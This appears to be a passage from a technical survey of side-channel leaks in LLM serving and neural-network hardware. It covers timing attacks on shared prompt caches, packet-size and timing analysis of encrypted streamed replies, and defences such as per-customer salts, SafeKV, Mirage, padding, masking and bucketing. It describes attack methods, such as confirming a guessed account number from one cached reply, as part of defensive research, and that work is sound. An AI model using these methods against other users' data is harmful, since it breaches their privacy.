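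Some servers make this harder by storing keys and values in blocks. vLLM, a widely used open-source server, normally uses blocks of 16 tokens and reuses a block only if all 16 match, which makes guessing a block of unknown tokens impractical. But many companies fill in a template, such as a request for the transactions of a certain account in a certain month. An attacker who knows the template has to guess only the account number. Blocks don't prevent the attacker from checking one particular number, which Addagada points out takes a single request.

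Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the difference in response time between cached and uncached replies grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model. It shrinks on faster chips. It disappears under heavy load, when waiting in the queue takes longer than processing the prompt, so an attack would work best when the server has little traffic.

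According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI shares cached prompts only within an organisation, Anthropic within a workspace and Google's Vertex AI within a project. Customers of these large providers are therefore exposed mainly to their own colleagues. vLLM shares its cache among all users by default, so the choice of defence matters most to a company that runs its own server for many customers.

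### A separate cache for each customer

The most thorough defence never lets one customer's request use another's saved results. In vLLM, this takes one extra value per request, a secret called a salt that is different for each customer. The server identifies each block of saved results by a hash, a short fingerprint that it computes from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. Adding the salt to the first block changes its hash and therefore all the later ones, so two customers' blocks never match, even if their prompts are identical.

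Computing the salt takes about 1.3 microseconds. The main overhead is lost cache reuse, which depends on what customers send. Chu and colleagues measured how much of the cached material in three datasets came from the same user and how much came from other users.

| Dataset | Reuse within one user's requests | Reuse between users |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT conversations | 7.1% | 25.5% |
| Multi-turn chats | 31.5% | 9.5% |
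| Multitask prompts | 0% | 63.1% |

Separate caches preserve only the reuse in the middle column. If the two kinds of reuse don't overlap, separate caches lose about a quarter of all reuse in the multi-turn chats, over three quarters in the ShareGPT conversations, and all of it in the multitask prompts.

The measured slowdowns vary just as widely. In tests by Chu and colleagues, isolation raised the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion. Yan and Zhang (2026) report in *Mirage* that the median rose by 44% to 46% on a model with 14 billion parameters at moderate load. On a model with 1.8 billion parameters, the time rose several-fold at higher loads, because repeated work used up the server's capacity sooner and requests began to queue. The two teams used different prompts and hardware, so an operator should measure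 reuse between its own customers before relying on either team's figures.

### Isolating only sensitive text

Much of the text that customers have in common, such as standard instructions, is harmless, so Chu and colleagues built SafeKV to isolate only the sensitive parts. Every new block is private at first. SafeKV checks it in the background, using rules to find patterns such as phone numbers, a small language model to check for what the rules miss, and the main model to decide cases where the small model's result is uncertain. The server shares a block between customers only after the block passes these checks.

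Compared with full isolation, SafeKV reduced the overhead in time to first token by up to 40.58% and raised throughput by up to 2.66 times. On average, it prevented the attacker from reliably telling a cached sensitive prompt from an uncached one in more than 94% of tests.

The protection depends on the classifier's accuracy. The small model was about 97% accurate on simple prompts but only 50% or so on longer ones whose sensitivity depended on context. The main model could raise the latter figure to over 90%, but it checks only the cases where the small model has low confidence. If the small model labels a private detail as harmless with high confidence, the server shares it. Pennas and colleagues give examples that their version of SafeKV missed, including "I pick up insulin weekly", which reveals a medical condition without naming one.

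SafeKV also makes a block private again if it detects suspicious reuse. To do this, it divides the number of different users of a block by the number of times they reuse it. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which ratios are suspicious. In one passage, a high ratio is suspicious if only one user needed the block before. In another, a low ratio is suspicious because an attacker makes many requests from few accounts. An operator would need to know which rule the software applies, since an attacker could choose the number of accounts to avoid triggering it.

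The checks use the accelerator. When Pennas and colleagues ran the small model on the same A100 as a 13-billion-parameter main model, each check took 2.6 seconds on average. Under load, the server sometimes deleted blocks from the cache before it had cleared them for sharing. SafeKV did much better when the checks ran on a separate chip.

Pennas and colleagues designed CacheSolidarity, which needs no classifier. The server records who created each cached block. When a second customer reuses a block, the server marks the point where the two prompts diverge. Later customers can reuse text up to that point but not another customer's text beyond it. An attacker who tries one name after another in the same template therefore gets at most one useful answer. CacheSolidarity's performance stayed within 5% to 10% of full sharing, and it had up to 70% more reuse and up to 30% lower latency than separate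 caches.

That one answer can still reveal a secret. Pennas and colleagues estimate that an attacker using a language model to fill in the missing words would guess right the first time for 3.24% of prompts that contain secrets. Someone who already suspects that a clinic has asked about a particular patient could confirm it from a single fast reply, without having to guess.

### Separating prompts only where they diverge

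KVGov, the system in Addagada's paper, can keep the shared opening of a prompt in a common cache. The server adds the salt where private text begins instead of adding it to the first block. Earlier blocks therefore have the same hashes for every customer, and all later blocks have hashes that differ between customers.

Addagada estimates that this keeps about 93% of the benefit of full sharing, assuming that the first 2,000 of the prompt's 2,119 tokens are shared and the rest are private. Processing the whole prompt takes 149.6 milliseconds, or 0.0706 milliseconds per token, and full sharing would save 116.8 milliseconds. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a shorter shared opening.

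| | 2,000 shared tokens | 1,500 shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Private tokens to process | 119 | 619 |
| Time to process them | 8.4 ms | 43.7 ms |
| Total, including 32.8 ms for a cached reply | 41.2 ms | 76.5 ms |
| Time saved, compared with 149.6 ms | 108.4 ms | 73.1 ms |
| Share of the full 116.8 ms saving | 92.8% | 62.6% |

Nobody has measured the 93%, because vLLM's salt option applies to the whole prompt and applying it from a later point would require changing the software. The calculation also assumes that 119 tokens take the same time per token as 2,119, although accelerators usually process short stretches of text less efficiently. The underlying measurements aren't precise enough to settle this. The cached reply took 5.9 milliseconds longer with the shorter prefix than with the longer one, a difference of about 70% of the 8.4 milliseconds that the estimate adds.

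In another way, the estimate is too pessimistic, because it compares the method with a server that has already cached all 2,119 tokens. If the last 119 are unique to one customer, no other customer's request could have put them in the cache, so a server with full sharing would have to process them too. Separating the prompts at that point then takes no extra time. Separation prevents reuse only when two customers send the same private text, which is also when sharing would leak information.

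For this to work, the operator must know where private text begins. A template that puts the customer's name in the second line leaves almost nothing to share, so the fixed instructions should come first and the personal details last. If the operator places the boundary too late, some private text stays in the shared cache. Anyone on the server can also still try to guess the shared opening. Addagada notes that such openings often contain a company's own policies and tool definitions, so a company that wants to hide them from other tenants needs a salt from the first block.

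### Delaying only the reply

An attacker can see only when a reply arrives, so Yan and Zhang's Mirage lets all customers share the cache but delays suspicious replies until an uncached one would have arrived. The accelerator doesn't repeat any work and can serve other requests during the delay. Mirage delays replies only when someone appears to be guessing, because delaying every reply would remove the speed that customers gain from the cache. Small random delays would fail for the same reason as on microcontrollers.

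To detect guessing, Mirage counts how many different continuations a user has sent after the same sensitive prefix. Each new continuation adds one point to a score $S$, which decays by half a per cent per second. If $t$ seconds have passed since the last request,

$$S_{\text{new}} = 0.995^{\,t}\,S_{\text{old}} + 1$$

Exact repeats add nothing to the score. With the default settings, the server delays replies while the score is above 1. The first continuation raises the score to exactly 1 and gets a reply without delay. A second continuation a few seconds later raises it to nearly 2, and the score then takes about 138 seconds to fall back to 1. The score is stored outside the accelerator's memory, so an attacker can't reset it by flooding the cache.

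Mirage then sets a target start time near the slow end of recent uncached replies, plus a safety margin. In one test, a cached reply that would normally have started after about 150 milliseconds started after 418. Mirage adds the same delay, here 268 milliseconds, to every later piece of the answer. If it delayed only the first piece, the next ones would arrive in a burst, which would show that the reply had been ready early.

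Leaving the accelerator free matters most when the server is near full capacity. Yan and Zhang had 64 customers share one sensitive prefix on a server with an eight-billion-parameter model. The table shows the time to first token.

| Defence | 8 requests per second | 16 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 ms | 542 ms |
| Mirage | 91 ms | 611 ms |
| Separate caches | 88 ms | 1,858 ms |
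| SafeKV | 88 ms | 1,777 ms |

At the lower rate, the server had time to process the prefix again for each customer, so Mirage had no advantage. At the higher rate, the extra work made separate caches about three times as slow. In a throughput test with the same model, Mirage completed up to 1.6 times as many requests per second as separate caches. The tests used single A40 chips and models with up to 14 billion parameters, so the gain on larger servers is unknown.

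### What still leaks, and which honest users wait

On the 14-billion-parameter model, an attack that recovers the first token of a private detail succeeded 92.4% of the time without protection and 0.2% with Mirage. Yan and Zhang also trained classifiers to tell cached replies from uncached ones. Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random cached reply above a random uncached one, so guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers that used the timing of the whole reply scored 0.98 to 0.99 without protection and 0.56 to 0.60 with it. The highest score with protection was 0.63, from a classifier that used the gaps between tokens. A better classifier might score higher, so these scores give only a lower bound on the remaining leak.

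Mirage also lets the first guess through without a delay, so an attacker can still confirm one specific suspicion, as with CacheSolidarity. An operator can set Mirage to delay the first request too, but then every honest user of a sensitive prefix waits. In the test with the 418-millisecond delay, this setting raised an honest user's wait for the first reply from 150 to 417 milliseconds.

Mirage delays more honest requests when users share a counter. When all users shared one, their different questions looked like guessing, and Mirage delayed 93% of honest requests, from 25 to 87 milliseconds. In a simulation with a separate counter for each user, it delayed none. Anonymous users still share a counter, and one of them could deliberately keep it high to slow down the rest. Separate counters also allow every account one guess before delays begin, so they protect well only if accounts are hard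 to obtain in bulk.

The published settings appear to affect more people than this simulation suggests. The old score never decays to zero, so a second new continuation always pushes the total above the limit of 1. If a doctor asks a different question about the same patient ten minutes after the first, the score reaches 1.05 and the reply is delayed. In a chat, every turn after the first would be delayed, because each turn adds text and so counts as a new continuation. A limit of 1.5 would still catch rapid guessing, but would not delay a second question asked at least 138 seconds after the first.

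### What encrypted replies reveal

Cache defences protect customers from one another but not from someone who watches the network, such as an internet provider or the owner of a public Wi-Fi hotspot. Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but barely changes their length, so the observer sees the size and arrival time of each packet.

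McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained classifiers to tell from this sequence whether a user had asked about the legality of money laundering. They tested 28 models with 100 versions of that question and 11,716 unrelated questions. Their score combines the share of relevant conversations the classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, with 100% being perfect. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97%.

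They also estimate that for these 17 models an observer could find at least 5% to 20% of such conversations without a false alarm, even if only one in 10,000 was about the topic. The test was too small to establish this, because even with no false alarms among 11,716 questions, the true false-alarm rate could be about one in 3,900. At that rate, there would be two or three false alarms for every relevant conversation.

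Speculative decoding can make packet sizes reveal more about the text. To save time, a fast method proposes several tokens at once and the main model checks them together. A packet carries several tokens when the proposals are right but only one when they are wrong, so the pattern of packet sizes depends on the text. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used this pattern to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. On a remote vLLM server, they were right 77.6% of the time when the model's answers varied little between runs and 24% when they varied more, compared with 2% for guessing.

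### Padding, batching and dummy packets

A server can add meaningless bytes to each packet, send several tokens together, or mix in dummy packets. These defences use little or no accelerator time, but they increase traffic or make the text appear in larger, less frequent steps. The first three rows of the table show scores for recognising a topic. The remaining rows show how often the attacker identified the question when the server used REST, a form of speculative decoding that looks up likely continuations in a store of text.

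| Defence | Measured by | Attack without → with defence | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | McDonald and Bar Or | 97.5% → 92.9% | not reported |
| Batches of five tokens | McDonald and Bar Or | 98.2% → 94.8% | fewer, larger updates |
| Dummy packets | McDonald and Bar Or | 98.1% → 93.3% | 2–3 times the traffic |
| Random padding, up to 48 bytes | Wei and colleagues | 100% → 27% | 5–8.7 times the text data |
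| Batches of 20 decoding steps | Wei and colleagues | 100% → 52% | 20 times as long between updates |
| Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes | Wei and colleagues | 100% → 2% | 230 times the text data |

The first three results are for GPT-4o mini, which McDonald and Bar Or chose because it was hard to defend. Sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested. But some services that already send four or more tokens at a time were still vulnerable, so a provider has to test its own model. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem. The researchers think current attacks probably can't exploit the remaining weakness in practice, although a score of 92.9% is still high.

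Constant padding is the only defence in the table that reduced an attack to guessing. Its overhead factor of 230 is large partly because the packets are small. The factor implies that an average packet contains about 4.5 bytes of text, so an answer sent in 500 packets would grow from about 2 kilobytes to 512, roughly the size of a photograph. Wei and colleagues also left out the formatting data sent with the text. If that data added 200 bytes to every packet, which is an assumed but plausible figure, total traffic would grow only sixfold.

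A smaller packet may be enough. Wei and colleagues chose 1,024 bytes to fit up to 128 tokens in one packet, at eight bytes per token. A server that never sends more than eight tokens at once could use 64-byte packets if it split longer tokens across packets. It would then send about 14 times as much data as the text itself.

Equal packet sizes don't hide arrival times. Wei and colleagues identified 14.4% of the questions from timing alone on a quiet server and 6.4% when they simulated a busy one. Hiding the timing would require sending packets at a fixed rate, with dummy packets whenever the model has no text ready. The rate would limit how fast users receive text, and an observer could still estimate the answer's length from when the packets stop.

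## Whether resistance and speed must trade off

Most of the defences so far slow inference, need more hardware or reduce accuracy, but measurements alone can't show whether they have to. That depends on whether protection can avoid these penalties entirely, how fast they grow as attacks get harder, and how close current designs are to the smallest possible penalty.

The best theory of how overhead grows with resistance is for masking. Most proofs that some overhead is unavoidable come from work on timing side channels, and they cover fewer situations than one might expect.

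### Why each extra share multiplies the attacker's work

Suppose each run of a device reveals a given share completely 1% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing about it. An attacker who misses even one share learns nothing about the secret. Two shares both leak in the same run about once in 10,000 runs, three shares once in a million, and four shares once in 100 million.

Real devices leak a little about every share on every run, but the effect multiplies in much the same way. Theorists measure such leakage as mutual information, the number of bits by which a trace reduces the attacker's uncertainty on average. In 2015, Duc, Faust and Standaert, in *Making Masking Security Proofs Concrete*, conjectured a simple limit for an attack on one masked value. If a trace contains $I$ bits about each of $d$ shares, an attacker with $m$ traces succeeds with a probability of at most

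$$P = 1-\left(1-I^d\right)^m$$

For small leaks, an attacker therefore needs at least $2.3/I^d$ traces for a 90% chance of success. The table assumes a leak of 0.01 bits per share. Its last two columns show the work for one masked multiplication by the method Ishai, Sahai and Wagner published in 2003.

| Shares | Minimum traces for a 90% chance | Partial products | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
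| 1 (no masking) | 230 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 23,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.3 million | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 230 million | 16 | 6 |

The number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of shares, because every share of one factor must be multiplied by every share of the other. The number of traces an attacker needs grows exponentially. Going from two shares to four quadruples the multiplications but forces the attacker to record 10,000 times as many traces. At BarraCUDA's 17 traces per second, recording would take 23 minutes with two shares, a day and a half with three, and five months with four.

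The trace counts are minimums, so the ratios between the rows are more reliable than the counts. A leak of 0.01 bits corresponds to noise with about 72 times the variance of the signal. By the earlier rule for correlation attacks, the unmasked device would then withstand about 2,000 traces, compared with the minimum of 230.

In a neural network with unmasked weights, the work for a weighted sum grows only in proportion to the number of shares, so four shares take four times the work instead of 16. The work of finding the sign for ReLU still grows with the square of the number of shares.

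Larger networks also give the attacker more values to attack. Duc and colleagues treat each element of a circuit as a separate chance of success. A language model with seven billion weights is about 2,500 times the size of BoMaNet, so it would give the attacker roughly 2,500 times as many chances. If each share leaked 0.01 bits, two extra shares would more than offset that increase.

### From conjecture to proof

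The exponential growth was known long before the formula. In 1999, Chari and others studied a single secret bit whose shares an attacker observes through random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that the number of observations needed to determine the bit grows at least as fast as $\sigma^d$. Their proof did not cover a device that computes on the shares.

Prouff and Rivain extended the result to a complete masked cipher in *Masking against Side-Channel Attacks* (2013). They showed that the information in a whole trace shrinks exponentially with the number of shares. But they assumed that the designer can add noise as the number of shares grows, and that old masks are replaced with new ones by a leak-free component, which no real chip has.

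Duc, Dziembowski and Faust removed the second assumption in 2014. They proved that a circuit that is safe from an attacker who reads a few wires exactly is also safe from one who sees a noisy signal from every wire. This connected the circuits of Ishai, Sahai and Wagner to real measurements, but the guarantee was too weak to use. Duc and colleagues restated it a year later. In that version, the attacker's chance of telling the masked circuit from a leak-free one is at most the number of gates multiplied by $e^{-d/12}$, where $d$ is the number of shares. Keeping that bound below 1% for a million gates would take more than 220 shares.

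Duc and colleagues suspected that the factor of 12 came from the method of proof, not from the physics. Later work has closed much of the gap:

- Masure, Rioul and Standaert (2022), in *A Nearly Tight Proof of Duc et al.'s Conjectured Security Bound*, proved almost the conjectured limit for a single masked value. Earlier proofs had guaranteed only the square root of the conjectured growth. With three shares and 0.01 bits per share, that is the difference between about 1,000 traces and about a million, before constant factors.
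- The constant in that proof still got worse as the number of possible values grew. Béguinot, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Removing the Field Size Loss from Duc et al.’s Conjectured Bound*, eliminated this loss.
- Masure and Standaert, in *Prouff & Rivain’s Formal Security Proof of Masking, Revisited*, covered a complete cipher with a realistic number of shares and a realistic amount of noise. They again had to assume that replacing the masks leaks nothing. They have since corrected one proof and withdrawn a separate section that they couldn't repair.

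These proofs don't carry over directly to neural networks. Prouff and Rivain assume that uniformly random inputs make every intermediate value in the cipher uniformly random too. ReLU breaks this assumption because it turns many different totals into zero. The 2014 approach works for any circuit, including a neural network, but requires hundreds of shares. A designer who estimates a masked network's resistance from the table above is therefore relying on a well-supported conjecture.

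The choice of leakage model can even change which design looks safer. In *Bypassing the Random-Probing Model in Masking Security Proofs*, Béguinot, Brian and Masure (2026) constructed two masked implementations. The one that is more secure in the simplified model behind most earlier proofs, in which each value leaks either completely or not at all, is less secure in the more realistic model of noisy leakage.

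All these theorems state how much resistance masking provides. None of them proves that a different defence couldn't provide the same resistance for less.

### When the device is too quiet

Masking amplifies existing noise, so without noise, extra shares may achieve nothing. *Connecting Leakage-Resilient Secret Sharing to Practice* (Faust, Masure and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example in which an attacker can read the exact number of ones in each Boolean share. The value 5 (0101) might have the shares 1100, 0110 and 1111, which contain eight ones in total. The value 7 (0111) might have the shares 1100, 0110 and 1101, which contain seven. XOR cancels ones in pairs, so the total is odd only if the secret has an odd number of ones, however many shares there are.

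Each trace therefore reveals one bit about the secret, whether the secret is split into three shares or 30. If the masked value is the product of an unknown 8-bit weight and a known input, each new input could rule out about half of the remaining candidates. A dozen or so traces might be enough to identify the weight, although some weights, such as 5 and 10, can't be told apart this way.

In simulations by Duc and colleagues, masking reached its full effect once the signal variance was below about a tenth of the noise variance. By the rule for correlation attacks, an attack on an unprotected device at that threshold needs about 300 traces. Designers can therefore test the unprotected device before masking it. If an attack succeeds with fewer than a few hundred traces, the device probably has too little noise for masking to work well.

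MaskedNet's test board had slightly too little noise by this standard, since an attack broke the unprotected circuit after about 200 traces. That corresponds to a leak of about 0.11 bits, so two shares should multiply the attacker's work by about nine. The measured factor was about 18, which is close for such a rough calculation and suggests that the weak result came largely from the board rather than from a mistake in the masking.

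Adding noise helps a masked design more than an unmasked one. Ten times the noise variance would raise the number of traces needed to attack the unprotected circuit from 200 to about 1,700. With two shares, the number grows with the square of the variance, so the second-order attack on MaskedNet would need about 370,000 traces instead of 3,700. A noise generator could therefore justify its power use on a masked chip even if it hardly seems to on an unprotected one.

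Masked multiplication also makes each share leak more than once. With $d$ shares, the circuit uses each share in $d$ partial products, and an attacker who combines these signals may learn up to $d$ times as much about that share. The table therefore replaces $I$ with $dI$ in the formula. This is pessimistic because it assumes the attacker combines the signals perfectly.

| Shares | Minimum traces at 0.01 bits per use | Minimum traces at 0.1 bits per use |
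|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 230 | 22 |
| 2 | 5,800 | 56 |
| 3 | 85,000 | 84 |
| 4 | 900,000 | 89 |
| 5 | 7.4 million | 73 |

Every share improves protection on the noisier device, but on the quieter one the fourth share adds almost none and the fifth makes the device easier to attack, even though each share adds computation. More shares are therefore not always safer, and designers try to use each share as few times as possible.

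Using arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number may reduce the need for noise. The parity attack depends on binary values falling into groups, such as odd and even, that addition preserves, and numbers that wrap around at a prime have no such groups. Faust and colleagues proved that if each share leaks the number of ones in its binary form, even without noise, a larger prime can increase the protection that each share adds. If a single bit of each share leaks instead, a larger prime doesn't help.

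ModuloNET wraps its sums at 32,768, a power of two, so it doesn't have this protection. A version that wraps at a prime such as 131,071 seems possible, since the weighted sums would work the same way. But its designers would need a new way to find the sign and would have to measure how much the change adds to the circuit.

### When shares leak together

The formula also assumes that each share leaks separately. Glitches and overwritten registers break this separation, and adding noise doesn't restore it. Suppose that two shares leak 0.01 bits each, which gives 0.0001 bits about the secret, and that a flaw in the processor leaks another 0.001 bits about both shares at once. An attacker then needs about 2,300 traces to exploit the flaw, compared with about 23,000 to combine the separate leaks.

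Increasing the noise variance tenfold would reduce the intended leak a hundredfold but the leak through the flaw only tenfold. The attacker would then need 23,000 traces if the flaw were present and 2.3 million if it were not. Duc and colleagues saw this pattern in their simulations, where even a small flaw determined how much information leaked at high noise.

Extra shares can also add work without adding much resistance. If a processor combines shares in pairs wherever they leak, an attacker needs only two signals to cover four shares, so a program with four shares resists attacks about as well as one with two. Removing the flaw, for example by clearing a register between shares, adds far less work than doubling the number of shares again.

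### Replying only at a few fixed times

A service can hide how long each request takes by padding every reply to the worst-case time, but then every user waits as long as the slowest request. Bucketing, which Köpf and Dürmuth (2009) developed for cryptography in *A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks*, is a compromise. The service sets a few fixed reply times after each request and holds a finished reply until the next of those times.

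In an invented example, a service takes between 50 and 100 milliseconds, with all times in that range equally likely. An attacker wants to learn which of ten equally likely medical procedures a patient had.

| Permitted reply times | Average added delay | Most that one reply time can reveal | Attacker's best chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (at 100 ms) | 25 ms | 0 bits | 10% |
| 2 (at 75 and 100 ms) | 12.5 ms | 1 bit | 20% |
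| 4 | 6.3 ms | 2 bits | 40% |
| 8 | 3.1 ms | 3 bits | 80% |

Doubling the number of permitted reply times halves the added delay and doubles the attacker's best chance. An attacker reaches that upper limit only if the reply times separate the procedures perfectly. Two permitted times could still be a sensible choice here, because they halve the delay and keep the attacker far below the 61% to 70% that Asher and colleagues achieved against undefended services on their own hospital data.

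The limits hold for one reply, or for exact repeats of one request. In *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, Terauchi and Antonopoulos show that an attacker who can vary the request may still learn the whole secret. In their example, the attacker sends a position, and the program takes the slower of two paths if the secret has a 0 there. Even with only two permitted reply times, each request reveals one bit, so the attacker can recover the secret by requesting every position.

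They also prove when bucketing is safe. The running time may depend on the secret, but it must not depend on anything the attacker chooses, and the program's ordinary outputs must not reveal the secret. A model that skips zeros does not meet these conditions if the attacker chooses the inputs and wants to learn the weights. Bucketing suits a service better when the secret is another user's data and the attacker can't change the rest of the request.

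Cryptographers can often meet the condition with blinding, which randomises the input before the computation and undoes the change afterwards. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, proved that a secure public-key system remains secure against timing attacks if it uses both blinding and bucketing. Neural networks have no general equivalent of blinding. In a ReLU network without biases, one could multiply the input by a random positive number and divide the output by it, but every zero would stay zero, so zero-skipping would take exactly as long as before.

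Permitted times are also hard to enforce exactly on real machines. *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems* reports that bucketing still greatly reduces the leak, although blurred boundaries make it less effective. An attacker who repeats a request many times could average out some of the blur, so the limits in the table are slightly too optimistic.

### Slowing down only when a prediction fails

Bucketing can leak a little with every request. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) introduced predictive mitigation, which limits the total leakage instead. The service sends replies on a predicted schedule. As long as each reply is ready on time, an observer learns nothing beyond the schedule. If a reply isn't ready, the service switches to a slower schedule, and only these switches leak information.

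Suppose a service starts by sending a reply every 10 milliseconds and doubles the interval whenever it misses a slot, up to 160 milliseconds. The interval can double at most four times. Over 1,000 replies, this allows about 42 billion timing patterns, so the timing reveals at most about 35 bits. Bucketing with two permitted times could reveal up to 1,000 bits. Over 10,000 replies, the limits would be about 49 bits with doubling and 10,000 with bucketing.

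Askarov and colleagues prove that a designer can achieve any chosen limit on the leak, with some loss of performance. In the example, performance falls because four unusually slow requests are enough to leave every later user with a reply only every 160 milliseconds. A practical service would eventually have to return to the faster schedule, and each return would allow more information to leak. The 35-bit limit also protects a small secret poorly, since those bits could include four complete 8-bit weights.

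A defence that leaks slightly can be the better choice if the rest of the system compensates. *Tools for the Evaluation and Choice of Countermeasures against Side-Channel Attacks* (Doychev, 2016) modelled the choice of defence as a game between a defender and an attacker. In some cases, a slightly leaky defence was faster than constant-time code without sacrificing security. But these results are for encryption keys, which a defender can lengthen or replace. A model's owner can't lengthen a weight to make up for lost bits, and replacing the weights means retraining the model.

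### Privacy between users of one processor

A user can also learn about other users by timing their own jobs. If a server handles jobs in the order they arrive, an attacker can keep sending very short jobs and see which ones finish late because another user's job was ahead of them. From these delays, the attacker learns when other users are active and how much work they send, but not what they send.

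The server can prevent this by giving each user fixed time slots and leaving them empty when that user has no work. With ten users and one-millisecond slots, each user gets one slot every ten milliseconds. A job that needs one slot waits five milliseconds on average and finishes after six. On an idle server that starts work at once, it would finish after one millisecond.

Better scheduling can't remove this delay entirely. A server that never idles while work is waiting must finish one user's jobs sooner when the others send less, and that user can notice. In *Delay optimal policies offer very little privacy* (2013), Kadloor and Kiyavash conclude that such scheduling gives users very little privacy, and this includes first-come-first-served, one of the most common policies. They had earlier proposed a policy that improves privacy by sometimes leaving the server idle, which adds delay.

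This impossibility result concerns delay in a simplified model in which users share one processor. The operator could avoid wasting the processor's time by filling empty slots with its own non-urgent work, such as training or overnight batches. That work would always have to stop before the next slot begins, and users would still have to wait for their slots.

### Savings that depend on the input

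The strongest argument that speed and secrecy must conflict is that when an optimisation saves work on only some inputs, the amount of work reveals which kind of input was processed.

Doychev gives an example from cryptography. A standard method for raising a number to a secret power goes through the binary digits of the exponent, squaring the running result for every digit and multiplying only when the digit is 1. An 8-bit exponent with three ones takes 11 operations, and one with five ones takes 13. An attacker who counts 11 operations knows that the exponent has three ones, which leaves 56 of the 256 possibilities. To hide the count, the program can always multiply and discard the result when it isn't needed. Every exponent then takes 16 operations, a third more than the unprotected average of 12.

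If the observed time is the same for every secret, it must be at least as long as the slowest secret requires. Runs that could have finished sooner must take that long too, so the average added time is the difference between the worst case and the average case.

Zero-skipping, early stopping and cached prompts all fit this pattern, as does any future optimisation that adapts to private data. But the proof applies only if the saving depends on something secret and the attacker observes the quantity saved.

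A remote attacker observes only the reply, so a service can keep the saved computation and delay the reply, as Mirage does with cached prompts. Yan and Zhang point out that even if the server delays every reply for a prefix, latency is no longer than with separate caches, and in every other case the saved computation is "pure gain".

That is true of the costs, but if the time saved goes to other users, their requests finish sooner, and someone who shares the accelerator might notice. Delaying the reply would then replace a leak through reply times with a weaker leak through the scheduler. Yan and Zhang count only timing visible in a client's own replies, so their tests don't settle how much the scheduler leak reveals.

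Delaying the reply doesn't protect against a probe on the chip. When an attacker has physical access to a battery-powered device, the argument that resistance and speed must trade off holds in full, because the energy saving from the optimisation also reveals the input.

Optimisations such as skipping weights in fixed, public positions or sharing the standard opening of a prompt can also remain safe, because they rely on public data. If four fifths of a program's work uses public data and masking slows the rest by a factor of 5.4, the whole program takes about 1.9 times as long.

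Even when the early layers of a network come from a public model, everything they compute from a user's private input is also private. Leaving those layers unmasked is reasonable only when the weights of the later layers are the only secret.

### Protected code that runs faster

Some protected programs are faster than the originals, such as the one by Maji and colleagues, which replaced slow floating-point routines with integer arithmetic. A negative overhead like this always means that the baseline was slower than it needed to be, rather than that security makes code faster. A user who doesn't need protection can still run the protected program, so the fastest program overall is always at least as fast as the fastest protected one.

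By the same reasoning, the overhead can be zero. This happens when the fastest program is already safe, as with the compiled ReLU that took 12 cycles for every input. An ordinary dense layer is similar on a processor whose multiplications always take the same time, because the layer performs the same operations whatever the data.

Speed and resistance can even improve together, as when parallel multipliers hide one another's weights.

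### Which trade-offs are unavoidable

The trade-offs fall into proved limits, features of current engineering and effects of the chosen baseline.

| Trade-off | Status | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a secret takes away savings that depend on it | Proved | The attacker observes the quantity saved |
| Hiding users' activity from one another adds delay | Proved in a simplified model | Users share a processor |
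| Fewer permitted reply times leak less but add delay | Limit on the leak proved, delay depends on the service | Running times vary |
| Masked multiplication grows with the square of the number of shares | Engineering | The design uses the standard method |
| Masked networks take several times the area or time | Engineering | Current designs |
| Protected code runs faster than the original | Baseline | The original was not the fastest available |

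The overhead of masking need not grow with the square of the number of shares, as it does in the fourth row. Any masked design has to handle every share at least once, so the work must grow at least in proportion to their number. Masure and Standaert describe the usual overhead as quadratic "or super-linear", which leaves room for methods between linear and quadratic. At four shares, a better method could save at most a factor of four. That saving would matter to a buyer, but one extra share on a noisy device can make the attack 100 times harder.

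Current designs are some way from these limits. With two shares and unsplit weights, the arithmetic has to run twice, or on twice the hardware, but control logic that never handles secrets needn't grow. A complete circuit could therefore be less than twice its original size, but ModuloNET is 3.6 times the size of its unprotected version. Most of the difference comes from finding the signs of values, converting between kinds of shares and generating random bits.

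Circuit designers are still improving these parts. The gadget by Wu and colleagues works for any Boolean function, while the earlier low-latency gadget it improves on handles only the multiplication of two inputs. Another team independently published an equally general gadget at about the same time. Neither team has applied its gadget to a neural network, where computing the sign of a wide total needs far more masked logic than the small cipher components Wu and colleagues used to test theirs.
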